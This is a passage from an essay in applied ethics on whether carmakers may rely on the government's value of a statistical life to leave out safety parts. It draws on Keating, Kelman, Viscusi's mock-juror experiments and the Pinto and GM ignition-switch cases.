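($50 × 0.5) − $40 = −$15 per car

It fails whenever the shareholders earn over 25 percent more than the buyers. That is likely for an ordinary family car, because wealthy households own most shares.

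Agencies already make a rough adjustment of this kind. Adler notes that American agencies use one average figure for everybody, whereas textbook cost-benefit analysis would value each person's risk at what that person would pay. An agency would therefore value the part at $40 even for a poor buyer who would pay only $20. This helps the buyer if the shareholders pay for the part, but if the firm adds the cost to the price, the buyer may have to spend $40 on something worth $20 to them.

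Income weights correct for how poor people are, but not for who lost out. Suppose the firm makes sports cars for millionaires and a teachers' pension fund owns it. With income weights, secretly leaving out the safety part looks even better than it does without them, because the money goes from rich buyers to retired teachers, but the buyers would still have every right to be angry.

Perhaps firms and agencies should aim for the largest total benefit and leave fairness to the tax system. Waisman reports that Adler prefers a "tax-system defense" of cost-benefit analysis to the claim that money measures well-being. Such a defence generally holds that taxes can redistribute income more efficiently than badly chosen safety rules can. This argument has some force for a government, which sets the taxes and makes thousands of decisions, so people who lose from one rule may gain from the next.

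A firm that keeps what it saves on safety gains at its buyers' expense every time, and it has no power to tax anyone. The 21 percent federal tax on corporate profits would take $10.50 of the $50, but Congress would decide how to spend it, and the buyers would still be $40 worse off. Tax offices know people's incomes but not who bought a car with a part missing, and they could hardly find out while the firm was hiding it. The firm knows which cars lack the part and can compensate their buyers by charging them less.

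## The duty not to cause deaths, and what may be weighed against it

A firm that tells buyers about the missing part and takes the full $50 off the price has answered most complaints about who keeps the money. But if the part prevents brake failure, four people will still die because of brakes the firm made. A government agency that decides not to require the part accepts the same four deaths, but it did not make the brakes. Most people think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, so this difference is a second reason why a firm cannot simply use the government's calculation.

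### Making the brakes and declining to regulate them

A carmaker that sells a car without a safety part creates a danger, even though leaving out a part sounds like doing nothing and so makes the firm look like the agency. By contrast, a workshop that could offer owners a cheap kit to strengthen the brakes, but decides not to, fails to rescue people from a danger that the carmaker created.

In *Between absolutism and efficiency*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating (2019) bases what manufacturers owe on this link. He argues that makers of protective gloves owe the wearers safe gloves because unsafe ones put them at risk. It would be "beyond bizarre", he writes, for a glove maker to answer an injured customer by giving money to the American Cancer Society because that would save more lives. A government can reason in roughly that way, and if $50 million would save more than four people when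 spent on cancer screening, it has a good reason to fund screening rather than brakes. But a carmaker that paid for the screening instead would still owe its customers brakes that work, even if it saved more people.

A firm most clearly causes deaths, rather than failing to prevent them, when its product is the source of the danger, as with failing brakes or a fuel tank that bursts. The case is weaker when the product lacks equipment that would protect people from something else. If a firm sells a light aircraft without a parachute and a pilot crashes it in a storm, the firm has failed to protect the pilot, but it would be odd to say that it caused the crash. Otherwise every manufacturer would be causing deaths by leaving out any safety device that anyone could invent. Whether leaving out a device counts as causing deaths depends largely on what people can expect of an ordinary car or aircraft,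 which changes over time.

The stricter duty comes from making the product, so it can apply to governments as well as firms. A road authority that leaves the barrier off its own bridge has built a dangerous bridge, and it owes drivers the same duty as any other maker.

Often someone else is also at fault. A speeding drunk driver hit Patricia Anderson's Malibu, and GM could say that he caused the burns. In *Negligence*, the law professor Kenneth Simons argues that we should judge whether a risk was unreasonable by "stopping the videotape" at the moment of decision, before anyone knows what will happen. When an engineer decides where to put a fuel tank, nobody knows which drunk driver will hit which car, but some certainly will. Crashes are the reason a tank needs protection. The drunk driver is still guilty, but his guilt does not weaken GM's duty.

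However, a firm is not to blame for every death it causes in this loose sense. A murderer can kill with a well-made kitchen knife, and no reasonable design would prevent that.

It matters more whether the user was at fault. If GM had written to Cobalt owners about the ignition switch, an owner who understood the letter and kept using a heavy key ring would have accepted some of the risk. GM sent the advice to dealers instead, so most owners accepted none of it. A pedestrian hit by a stalled Cobalt would not have accepted any risk, even if owners had received a clear letter.

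The distinction therefore holds in most of the cases that matter here, but it does not settle them. Every car design contributes to some deaths, so a duty never to contribute to a death would end car production. A carmaker needs to know what it may weigh against a risk of death.

### Keating's three standards

Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, describes three levels of precaution, each of which American law uses somewhere.

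| Standard | How far to reduce a risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Until no significant risk of serious injury remains, whatever the cost | Protective gloves |
| Feasible | As far as possible without threatening the survival of the activity | Rescuing trapped miners |
| Cost-justified | Until another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm | A ship damaging a dock |

The glove example comes from a Wisconsin court case. A hospital technologist who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves a shift developed a severe allergy and then asthma. At the trial she produced evidence that 5 to 17 percent of American health workers had the allergy, but when she first became sensitive to latex, doctors did not know this could happen. Discovering the risk sooner would have been very expensive and perhaps impossible, so the manufacturer would probably have passed a cost-benefit test. The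 court still found the gloves defective, because people who wear protective gloves reasonably expect that normal use will not make them ill.

In a 1910 case, a ship stayed tied to someone else's dock through a violent storm and battered it. Damaging the dock was much cheaper than losing the ship, so the court allowed it but made the shipowner pay for the damage. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, thinks cost-benefit analysis gives the right answer here because payment can make up for damage to a dock. Keating contrasts this with death and crippling injury. No later payment can make those fair, so the decision to impose the risk has to be fair when someone makes it.

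The two stricter standards rest on the claim that avoiding serious harm has priority over providing benefits. Keating defines harm as an impairment, such as blindness, a lost limb or chronic pain, that damages powers people need whatever they want from life. The value of a benefit depends much more on the person. Exceptional hand-eye coordination, for example, is indispensable to a tennis player but of little use to a law professor. We also accept some ways of protecting people from harm that we wouldn't accept as ways of benefiting them. I may break your arm without your consent to save you from drowning, but not to inject a serum that would make you as clever as the philosopher David Hume.

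Keating's best-known example comes from Scanlon, the founder of contractualism. Transmitting equipment has fallen on a television technician during a World Cup match watched by tens of millions of people. He is in agony and, in Keating's version, may die. Freeing him means interrupting the broadcast for thirty minutes. If 40 million viewers would each pay a dollar to see the match without a break, their enjoyment is worth $40 million, as much as the four lives in the car example. Yet nearly everyone would stop the broadcast, even if the audience doubled. Keating concludes that no number of small disappointments adds up to something comparable with one person's agony.

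That seems right about the technician, but the carmaker's case is different. The technician is a known person who is already suffering, while each buyer of the car has a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying for lack of the part. Broadcasters put up masts knowing that a worker will occasionally fall, and few people think that makes television wrong. Keating accepts this kind of risk because, he says, we cannot farm, build or drive without endangering someone, and giving up these activities would leave everybody worse off, including the people this was meant to protect. So even his strictest standard removes only "significant" risks.

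The word "significant" causes trouble when a firm judges each missing part on its own. In 1975 American small cars had about 327 deaths for every million on the road, according to figures in John Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto*. Modern cars are safer, but four extra deaths over the whole life of a million cars would still be hard to notice. The firm could therefore call the risk insignificant and leave the part out, even under the safe standard. By the same reasoning, it could leave out a hundred such parts and cause 400 deaths.

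Keating's classification of driving avoids this result. He doubts that driving is a single activity, but to the extent that it is, he applies the feasible standard to it, because the harm is irreparable, which makes cost-benefit analysis the wrong test, and because we can neither make driving safe nor give it up. Since the risk of driving as a whole is plainly significant, a carmaker would have to fit every safety part the industry can afford.

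### Profit, and where cost comes back in

Keating distinguishes harm from loss. One business may ruin another by selling something better, but its owner may not break a competitor's finger. Most people would rather have a broken finger than go bankrupt, so the difference cannot be how bad each is for the victim. People accept the risk of losing money to competitors when they go into business, but they do not accept bodily harm. Shareholders suffer an ordinary business loss when the firm fits the part, whether they give up $10 or $500 each. They may also earn the money back next year, while a lost life cannot be recovered.

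Some profit is more important than that, because a carmaker that never makes any will close, and people need cars to get to work and to hospital. The feasible standard therefore does not require precautions that would endanger the long-run survival of the activity. It gives no weight to an extra $50 million in profit for a healthy carmaker. Nor does it protect any particular firm. If a badly run company cannot afford brakes that its rivals fit easily, the standard still requires them, because carmaking will survive even if that company closes.

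Cost can also matter before an industry is in danger. Keating would not cut pesticide residues so far that food production fell and people went hungry, because adequate food is as urgent as health. A carmaker could make a similar argument about price. Adding $50 to the price of a new car will keep very few people in an old one, but adding $5,000 might keep many poorer drivers in cars with worse brakes and no airbags. The firm would then be weighing one risk to safety against another, which could justify leaving out a safety feature.

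The standard applies only to activities that are too important to give up. Keating says it originally covered basic industries such as cotton milling and petroleum refining. A toy that cannot be made safe is not that important, so its maker could not argue that a safer version would be unprofitable and would have to stop selling the toy.

Buyers who know about the missing part pose a problem for Keating's view. He thinks it sensible for someone choosing a new car to ask whether a safety device is worth its price, since that person gets both the money saved and the risk. He opposes treating a crowd of separate people as though they were one person making that choice. The feasible standard would require the $50 part even for buyers who understood the risk and wanted the discount, yet his own reasoning seems to let them decline it. That reasoning gives much more protection to pedestrians and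 to buyers who don't know they have a choice.

### Three critics

The law professors Mark Geistfeld, Mark Grady and Dan Priel criticized Keating's argument, and he answered them together in 2019. He thinks all three tend to assume that anyone who allows any trade-offs must be doing cost-benefit analysis.

Grady cited a case in which a power line snapped in a storm and touched a telephone wire, and a loud noise injured a woman using the phone. The woman said the company should have insulated the line or hung a basket beneath it. The court found that either measure would have left broken lines live and put pedestrians at greater risk of electrocution. Grady called this a cost-benefit analysis, but as Keating points out, the court compared one danger with another and gave no weight to the company's money. Keating's argument is stronger, because a carmaker can always refuse a part that would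 prevent four deaths and cause five without appealing to the value of a statistical life. Grady also observed that American juries can reach almost any verdict they like. Keating agrees, but juries give no reasons, so their verdicts are little evidence of what they think of harm.

Priel's criticism is more damaging. He argues that people's reactions to risk are inconsistent, and that psychology explains them better than any principle does. We care more about victims we can see than about those we can't, and more about unusual dangers than familiar ones. He asks whether society should spend $500,000 on preventing car accidents or on preventing heart attacks, a choice in which favouring visible victims would lead to more deaths. Keating replies that almost nobody ever faces that choice, whereas particular people owe particular precautions to those they endanger. This is a good answer for a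 carmaker, which is not responsible for preventing heart attacks. It defends the World Cup example less well, because there we may be certain partly because we can picture the technician.

Geistfeld tries to keep cost-benefit analysis while giving up the idea that only total welfare matters. In his approach, people start with a right to physical security, so the analysis uses the amount of money they would accept to bear a risk instead of the amount they would pay to remove it. Keating objects that someone with a real right could refuse to sell it at any price, and that one refusal could block the whole risky activity. He also distrusts using money to compare things as different as a death and a lower price.

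The first objection has some force, since most shoppers in the insecticide survey refused any discount for a higher risk. But a firm could use Geistfeld's version more easily than Keating's. If car buyers would want 25% more to accept a car without the part than they would pay to have it fitted, the protection is worth $50, which equals the cost of the part. If they would want more than that, the firm must fit the part. The official figure assumes that the two amounts are about equal, so it would then be wrong for a firm whose product puts people at risk.

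### Whether rights can do without adding up

Barbara Fried calls cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for judging acts that are useful but risky. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, says she was arguing against every supposed alternative, not only the feasible standard.

Her challenge is hard to answer. A theory of rights can forbid slavery outright, without setting an acceptable level of it, but a right not to be endangered by anyone would forbid all driving. If the right allows small risks, someone has to say how small and for what purpose, and that is hard to do without counting the people who gain and the people who may die.

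Keating concedes that an absolute right against risk is impossible. He also accepts comparing numbers of lives when only lives are at stake. If a government could require either reversing cameras or automatic braking, but not both, he would choose whichever saved more people. But he refuses to add up small gains until they outweigh a death. In his view, saving a million buyers $50 each cannot justify killing four pedestrians, because no single buyer gains anything comparable to a life.

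This rule fails when it is applied to a hundred parts, though it is attractive for one. At $50 each, a hundred parts add $5,000 to the price of a car, which decides whether many buyers can afford one, even though no single part makes that difference. Someone must add up the small sums to tell when they have become a serious burden, and must also estimate how many deaths the hundred parts prevent. Keating's standard of feasibility only postpones this calculation, because its test is whether an industry would survive, and an industry may survive long after its poorer customers can no longer afford its products.

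Fried is therefore right that nobody can choose safety measures without adding up costs and benefits, but it does not follow that everything belongs in the sum at its market price. A city deciding whether to hold a noisy festival near a hospital might count every patient whose sleep it would disturb and give no weight to the pleasure some people take in annoying the sick. A carmaker could likewise add up what a part would cost its poorer customers without including its own profit in that sum.

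### Putting a price on a life

Some critics object to the price itself. In "Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique" (1981), Steven Kelman argues that an act can be right even if its costs exceed its benefits. He imagines two friends on an Arctic expedition. One is dying and asks the other to return in ten years and light a candle there. The survivor promises and tells nobody. Kelman thinks it would not be wrong to make the journey, even though it would be a nuisance and benefit no one. He holds that duties such as keeping promises and not killing, though not absolute, have a weight of their own that a total of costs and benefits leaves out.

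Kelman also fears that pricing something makes people value it less, as praise loses its worth when someone has paid for it. Calling a life priceless may be bad economics, but it expresses a resolve to protect that life. The usual reply is that nobody can avoid pricing lives, since a regulator who spends $1 billion to save 100 people has "in effect" valued each at $10 million or more. Kelman answers that the regulator judged these lives to be worth this effort, and that the $10 million, which someone else calculated later, played no part in the decision.

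That describes the reasoning accurately, but it doesn't show that the regulator was right to skip the division, because another rule might have saved 300 people for the same money. The GM ignition switch is also a problem for Kelman, because refusing to put a price on a death protects people only if it makes somebody more careful. The engineers' emails put no price on a death, and the engineers gave deaths no weight in their comparison.

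The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson questions two assumptions the method depends on. One is that a value measured in one setting holds in another, so that miners' wages can be used to value the safety of a driver's brakes. The other is that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to someone else. Hansson argues that people have a claim not to be exposed to danger by others, and that this claim can be overridden only when the danger is part of a fair system of shared risks that also benefits them, as he thinks driving is. A carmaker that sells a car without disclosing a danger it knows about offers the buyer no similar benefit in return.

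In *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2005) argues that such critics blame the method for the way people use it. She describes it as a formal way of adding things up that can include rights and fairness if the analyst gives them weight. An analyst can count an unfairly distributed risk as a higher cost than a fairly distributed one. Someone who believed that no product may violate a person's right not to be given cancer could even assign such a violation a value of negative infinity. She also argues that critics have no better method. They appeal to wisdom and intuition but do not say whose intuition should prevail when people disagree.

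If an analyst treats causing a death as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of causing one counts as infinitely bad. The analyst could then no longer distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in a billion, and would have to reject every product that carried either. Finite weights avoid this problem, but someone has to choose them.

Shrader-Frechette successfully defends the method, but her defence does little to help the firm. If the result depends on the weights, the firm cannot present the official figure as a neutral fact that settles the matter. And if the fault lies with biased users, a company that saves $50 million when the part fails the test has a financial reason to be biased. Shrader-Frechette recommends having groups with different ethical assumptions produce rival analyses, and reports that Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have done this successfully. A carmaker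 could do the same by paying a consumer group to check its numbers.

### Greed and the brakes

Suppose two carmakers leave out the same brake part, tell buyers, and cut their prices by $50. Managers at the first think customers will prefer the cheaper car, while managers at the second care only about their bonuses. Buyers of either car get equally good brakes and an equally good deal. If the first firm has done nothing wrong, it is hard to see how the second has, even though its managers are worse people. On this view, a profit motive can make a firm more blameworthy for a wrong, but it cannot make a permissible design wrong.

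This would undercut much of the anger at Ford. In *Polishing up the Pinto*, Danley asks how far we can infer moral blame from a legal verdict, and the Pinto cases give good reason to be careful. The jury in Grimshaw's case punished Ford heavily, while an Indiana jury acquitted it of reckless homicide in a case about its handling of the Pinto's recall. Danley also cites figures that put the Pinto's overall death rate 8.7 percent below the average for small cars in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976. The Volkswagen Beetle did much worse, and he wonders why nobody wrote about "VW Madness". Ford's motive for the tank's position is also less clear than the popular story suggests. Documents that Schwartz found suggest that Ford first planned to put the tank above the axle and moved it because of difficulties with the hatchback. This didn't make the tank any safer in a rear-end crash, but it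 makes greed a less complete explanation.

Blame is also easy to exaggerate after a disaster. Simons describes evidence that people think a choice looked riskier beforehand if they know it ended badly. A jury that has seen a burned child will find it hard to judge how risky the design looked when the firm chose it.

Even so, reasons can affect whether an act is right. Simons imagines two drivers who speed. Amy is taking her child to hospital in an emergency. Beatrice is late for a business meeting, and if she misses it, several people may die because a new health service is delayed. More lives may depend on Beatrice's journey, yet only Amy seems justified. The difference is that Amy can point to a child in danger, whatever she is feeling or thinking about as she drives. She would still be right to hurry if she secretly enjoyed the excuse to drive fast.

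A profit motive therefore affects how much to blame the managers. Whether the firm may leave a danger in place is a separate question, which depends partly on whether profit is the only justification it can offer. Jonathan Wolff, a philosopher who has written about blame and shame in public safety, argues that an assessment of a hazard should consider its cause as well as its likelihood and severity. Blame then has a proper role in the assessment, and a society may sensibly spend more to stop companies from hiding defects than to prevent the same number of deaths from falling trees.

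The defensible claim is that a firm may not leave a known danger in its product when its own gain is the only reason for doing so. If informed buyers receive the saving, their benefit is another reason, however greedy the firm's managers are. If the danger is to pedestrians, a small discount for other people is not enough. The firm needs a weightier reason, such as that the part would create a greater danger or make cars too expensive for many people. A firm that quietly keeps the $50 has no such reason, even if its managers believe they are following the government's method. Those managers would deserve less blame than managers who knew better, but they should still have fitted the part.

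## The case for letting firms use the official figure

Managers who leave out a $50 part because it fails the government's cost-benefit test can argue that every car lacks some part that would have saved somebody, and that a maker that fitted every safety part its engineers could think of would have no customers. The maker has to stop somewhere, and the official figure gives it a stopping point that it did not choose for itself. Viscusi, who has defended this view for decades, adds that carmakers would have built safer cars in the 1970s if they had used a proper VSL.

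### Lives and profits

The bluntest version of this case is *Sacrificing Lives for Profits* (2000), an essay by Dwight R. Lee, an economist at Southern Methodist University in Texas. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American group that promotes free markets, published it. Lee asks whether it is true that greedy corporations sacrifice lives to increase their profits and answers, "Of course it is." He says corporations do this routinely and that we are all better off because they do.

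Lee argues that because resources are scarce, more safety means less of something else that people want, such as money, comfort, fuel economy or a car that fits in a parking space. People make this trade all the time. Motorcyclists keep riding, although by Lee's figure their chances of surviving an accident would be 17 times greater in a car. As a graduate student, Lee drove a battered Volkswagen with a door that would not close completely, because he wanted to spend his money on education. When he had a family and a better income, he bought a Suburban, a very large SUV. A carmaker earns the most when it comes closest to the mix of safety, price and comfort that its customers want. Lee concludes that a carmaker that trades some safety for profit is doing what its customers want.

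Lee also thinks we overlook the people who lived longer because they spent the money saved on medicine, schooling or a better house. Nobody can see who they are, while everyone can see the victim of a crash and the part that would have prevented it. Lee has no doubt that they far outnumber the victims, though he gives no figures.

Lee's argument depends on buyers knowing the risk they are taking, as he did with his Volkswagen. He could see that the door did not close, he knew roughly what he was risking, and he kept the money. A buyer can't make that choice about a brake part they have never heard of. According to the essay's subtitle, adults should choose their own level of risk. That principle hardly applies to four of the six people burned in the Malibu case, his leading example of an excessive verdict, because they were the driver's children. The money saved on a safety part also pays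 for the car owners' medicine and schooling only if the firm passes it on to them. Shareholders buy medicine too, but they are mostly richer, so an extra dollar probably does less for their health.

Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* makes the case more carefully. Millions of people pay extra for antilock brakes and side airbags, but few buy a Hummer, and their choices show carmakers how much safety is worth to them. Viscusi says this leads to the right level of risk when buyers are informed and the person at risk is a party to the sale. He concedes that firms may leave out improvements worth their cost when buyers are not informed and rational, and that markets put no price on some risks, such as environmental hazards, which he leaves to regulation. The market argument therefore supports a firm that tells buyers about a missing safety part and cuts the price, but gives much less support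 to one that keeps quiet or whose cars endanger pedestrians.

### Refusing to name a figure

A company that refuses to put a value on preventing a death still implies one through its decisions about safety spending. Kelman would object that nobody at the firm had that amount in mind, but it is still a problem if different departments' decisions imply different amounts.

Suppose a company's seat engineers fit a $30 part that prevents one death per million cars, while its brake engineers reject a $10 part that would prevent five. For every million cars, the company is paying $30 million to prevent one death and refusing to pay $2 million each to prevent five others. Swapping the parts would save $20 million and prevent four more deaths.

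A firm using any single figure between $2 million and $30 million would have caught this mistake. That is a very good reason for a firm to have a figure, and one that people who dislike pricing lives should take seriously. However, it is not a reason to prefer the official figure to any other in that range, and it does not settle who should get the $20 million.

Two further advantages of the official figure are that somebody other than the firm sets it and that it is far higher than the values carmakers used in the past. An engineer in 1973 who valued a death at $200,000 would have paid at most 80 cents a car for a part that prevented four deaths in a million cars. At $1.8 million, roughly what later research implies for that year, the limit would have been $7.20, and every such part that cost between 80 cents and $7.20 would have gone into the car. Viscusi means this when he says that better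 numbers would have made cars safer, and it is true regardless of who keeps the savings.

Viscusi (2015) also doubts that firms have found anything better. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* describes corporate decisions about risk as less rigorous than the government's. A critic who shames firms out of using the value of a statistical life may therefore leave them with reasoning like that in the GM engineers' emails about the ignition switch.

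But the lives saved in 1973 would all have come from parts that passed the test, and the ethical claim is about parts that fail it. Economists would probably find this lopsided, since a limit that can only add parts to a car does little to limit spending. A firm can still leave a part out, though, if it has another good reason.

### Four million dollars a life

Viscusi thinks that a firm should ideally not have to pay punitive damages if it used a proper VSL and adopted every safety measure that passed the cost-benefit test. He ran two experiments to see how jurors would treat such a firm.

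In the first, 489 people eligible for jury service read a short account of a car accident. The maker could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the electrical design of 100,000 cars at $400 each, but it did not. The change would have cost $40 million in all, or $4 million for each life saved. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensatory damages, and the maker had since corrected the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any, and how much. Different groups read different accounts of how the maker had reached its decision.

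One group learned that the firm had done no analysis. The firm had thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one, and its car had one of the best safety records in its class. Another group learned that the firm had done a cost-benefit analysis and valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award. A third group learned that the firm had done the analysis using $3 million, the figure NHTSA was using at the time.

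Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, followed this with a second study, in which 206 more people read one of two new versions. In one, the firm had ignored a staff engineer's analysis. In the other, the firm explained that similar analyses had led it to strengthen the doors and add stability controls. It said that this time the extra cost to consumers was too high for the benefit, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money.

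| What the firm did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million | no lower | $10 million |
| Ignored its engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained why it uses such analyses | 76% | $1 million |

The firm that followed the regulator's method did worst, with a median award ten times that of the firm that had done no analysis. Explaining the method only brought the median back down to $1 million, and three-quarters of the group still wanted to punish the firm. Even the drop from 85 to 76 percent may be chance if the groups in the first experiment were about as small as the sequel's, at roughly a hundred people each. The gap between 89 and 76 percent within the sequel is less likely to be chance.

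Viscusi presents the firm's choice as the right one because the change cost $4 million per life saved, more than the regulator's figure of $3 million. Per car, the change cost $400 and was worth $300. But by his later account, research from around that time put the value of a statistical life at about $7 million, which makes the change worth $700 a car. By trusting the regulator's figure, the firm therefore left out a change its buyers would gladly have paid for, if they valued their lives as workers did. The participants did not know this, so it cannot explain why they punished the firm, but it weakens the complaint that they punished a sound decision.

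Another result supports Viscusi better. In another version of the no-analysis story, the safety change cost only $1 million per life saved, so leaving it out was plainly wrong even at NHTSA's figure. The share who favoured punitive damages rose only to 92 percent, and the median award stayed at $1 million. People hardly distinguished between a firm that had skipped a cheap safety change and one that had skipped an expensive one.

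### Why the higher figure cost more

Viscusi's explanation is anchoring. People who have to name a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen. He suggests that jurors who read that the firm already valued a life at $3 million felt they had to go well above that to make it more careful. Anchors do affect such awards. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, he describes giving 353 people a formula for setting punitive damages. They tended to abandon it when they heard what a plaintiff's lawyer was asking for or read about similar awards in the news.

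But anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because every group had seen the figure of $800,000. The median was $1 million when that figure was only the amount of the court award, and $3.5 million when the firm had also used it as the value of a life. People must therefore have been reacting to how the firm had used the figure. Anchoring also concerns the size of an award, and doesn't explain why more than eight in ten people wanted to make one.

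Viscusi's other explanation is hindsight. He quotes the federal judge Frank Easterbrook on a passenger who was hurt when someone pressed the stop button on an escalator. The injured passenger appears in court, but the court never sees the people who would have been hurt if the button were harder to find. Viscusi thinks jurors in the Chrysler case similarly compared a dead six-year-old with a 50-cent part, rather than comparing the cost of the part in every van with the small chance that any one van would need it.

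In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts Viscusi's results for the sake of argument but doubts that hindsight bias explains them. He points out that psychologists use the term only for the effect Simons describes, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Researchers detect it by comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not. Viscusi's participants all knew about the accident, and he has no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought it had been more probable. The cases they read differed in the firm's basis for its decision. MacCoun thinks several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Some would support Viscusi's view that jurors make systematic mistakes, while others suggest that risk analysis conflicts with ordinary ideas of justice and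 blame.

A conflict of values would be harder to remove than a mistake, because people may understand the analysis and still object to it. The follow-up study partly fits this reading, since most people still wanted to punish the firm after it explained itself. Instructions also seem to help little. In another of Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors were unable or unwilling to follow model instructions for setting efficient awards.

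Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote a 2002 book on juries and punitive damages with Viscusi and others, thinks people are applying a moral rule of thumb that one should not knowingly cause a death. The rule is a good one for most of life, because it is terribly wrong to carry on with a game or a garden project knowing that it will kill a neighbour. Sunstein thinks the rule gives the wrong answer when the deaths are few and are a side effect of something useful. For example, governments build highways knowing that people will die on them.

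Sunstein imagines two companies, each with ten million customers. One knows that its product will kill ten of them. The other knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Either could remove the danger for $100 million. He predicts, without having collected data, that people would punish the first company more severely, even though both have done exactly the same thing. He is surely right that treating them differently would be a mistake.

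A firm's knowledge still matters, because only a firm that knows about a danger can warn people. In Viscusi's first experiment, the firm that did no analysis believed the risk was insignificant, while the others had counted the expected deaths and gone ahead. People who punished those other firms more heavily may have been reacting to the pricing of lives, or to the fact that the firms knew of the danger and kept selling the car. Sunstein also excludes cases in which the rich benefit and the poor bear the costs, where he thinks fairness may justify departing from cost-benefit analysis. The complaint that a firm keeps what it saves by skipping safety spending is similar, so his criticism of the rule of thumb does not answer it.

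### Who kept the $400

No version of Viscusi's two experiments isolates the effect of what happened to the $400 saved on each car. The people who wanted to punish the firm may have assumed that it kept the money, but they may equally have thought that no saving could justify the deaths.

The version that brought support down to 76 percent comes nearest. It mentioned extra costs to consumers, which suggests that skipping the change saved buyers money. But it also said that the firm had used similar analyses to make its cars safer and had chosen other changes that might save more lives. Any of these points might have softened people's views. The last may well have been the most persuasive, since it describes a firm that gave up one safety measure for better ones.

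A direct test would keep everything else the same and vary only what the firm told buyers and what it charged them. One group of participants would learn that the firm had told buyers about the missing change and taken $400 off the price. A second would learn that it had said nothing and kept the $400. A third would learn that it had cut the price but said nothing, which would separate the effect of the money from the effect of the secrecy. If awards were equally high in all three groups, the objection would be to trading lives for money at all, and it would apply equally to governments. If awards fell sharply when buyers knew and got the discount, that would suggest that people's objection is the same as the one in the ethical claim. Even then, the experiment would show only what people believe about fairness, and they could be wrong.

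### Exxon and the mock jurors

Exxon helped to pay for the research in the 2002 book, which reprints the first experiment. A jury had ordered the company to pay about $5 billion in punitive damages after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it had an interest in evidence that juries set such awards badly. Lempert (1999) makes a fair point about company funding in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, which criticizes a different study, about a railway accident. He says that good scholars can do honest work with a company's money, but that a company that chooses which studies to fund can still distort the overall picture.

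Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) found more specific faults in the book's experiments. The accounts that people read were very short. They left out parts of real trials, such as the defence's arguments and its own proposals for damages, and what remained strongly favoured the injured side. This is a serious problem for predicting real verdicts from the mock ones. It matters less for comparing the versions, because all the groups read similarly thin material.

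Viscusi's participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Lempert raised this objection to the railway study and thought deliberation might reduce some biases. Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, rejected his critique as confusing and incorrect. Other experiments in the book suggest that deliberation can make things worse. Feigenson (2003) reports in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* that awards grew larger and less predictable when mock juries deliberated.

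Feigenson, a law professor, calls the finding about cost-benefit analysis striking and does not dispute it. He objects that the book measures juries against the goal of deterrence and ignores retribution, the punishment of conduct that people find reprehensible. A juror who punishes a firm for skipping a change that fails the cost-benefit test has made an error if punitive damages exist only to make firms take cost-justified precautions. But if they also exist to punish wrongdoing, the juror may have judged that it was wrong to leave ten people to die to save $400 a car. Pointing out that the change failed the test doesn't show that this judgment is mistaken, because the disagreement is about whether the test settles the matter.

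Judges might be an alternative to juries. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than ordinary people and were less inclined to demand zero risk. MacCoun is not convinced that judges are less prone to hindsight bias, because at least two studies have found it in professional judges.

Carmakers may also worry too much about juries. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, and only about 7 percent of them, fewer than two a year, concerned products. Awards of more than $100 million are rarer still. Viscusi lists eleven in motor vehicle injury cases nationwide, ten of them against American carmakers. But the company's own risk analysis featured prominently in five of the eleven, and company lawyers are likely to remember those.

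### A safe harbour

If real jurors resemble Viscusi's participants even slightly, he is right to fear that carmakers will stop analysing risks. That would be very bad even if firms should never use the VSL as an excuse, because a firm that does not count deaths will not discover which cheap parts would prevent them.

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a rule that gives legal protection to anyone who meets its conditions. A firm would qualify if it followed the procedures of federal regulatory analyses and used the Department of Transportation's VSL. If its analysis showed that a safety feature failed the cost-benefit test, the firm could present the analysis in its own defence, but the injured person's lawyers could not introduce it separately. If the feature passed and the firm left it out anyway, the analysis would not be protected.

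He also suggests that, in time, a stronger version might let firms file their analyses with the department for review and approval. If a firm's analysis met the government's standards and the firm had adopted the designs that passed, it would then have a defence against claims that its choice was negligent.

The proposal is sensible in that it gives firms a reason to count deaths and to value them at $14.2 million each instead of the level of a court award, and it offers nothing to a firm that skips a safety measure its own analysis supports. Whether it would work depends first on who checks the numbers, and in the basic version no outsider has to check them before an accident. Fitting the $50 part to a million cars would cost $50 million. At $14.2 million a death, the part passes if it prevents four deaths, worth $56.8 million, but fails if it prevents three, worth $42.6 million. A firm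 that estimates three saves $50 million and can keep its analysis from the other side's lawyers, while a firm that estimates four gets no protection if it skips the part.

A firm can also underestimate deaths without cheating. In 2005, even an honest estimate of the deaths from GM's ignition switch would have been far too low, and the safe harbour might have protected GM.

Government review would help, but Viscusi himself says that agencies such as NHTSA lack the resources to monitor products in detail. An agency can also approve a bad number that it produced itself. Ford's rollover table, which probably used NHTSA's own value for a death, is the closest historical precedent for the analysis Viscusi wants firms to file. A safe harbour in 1973 would very likely have covered it. Tying legal protection to the official figure would also give carmakers a new reason to lobby for a lower one.

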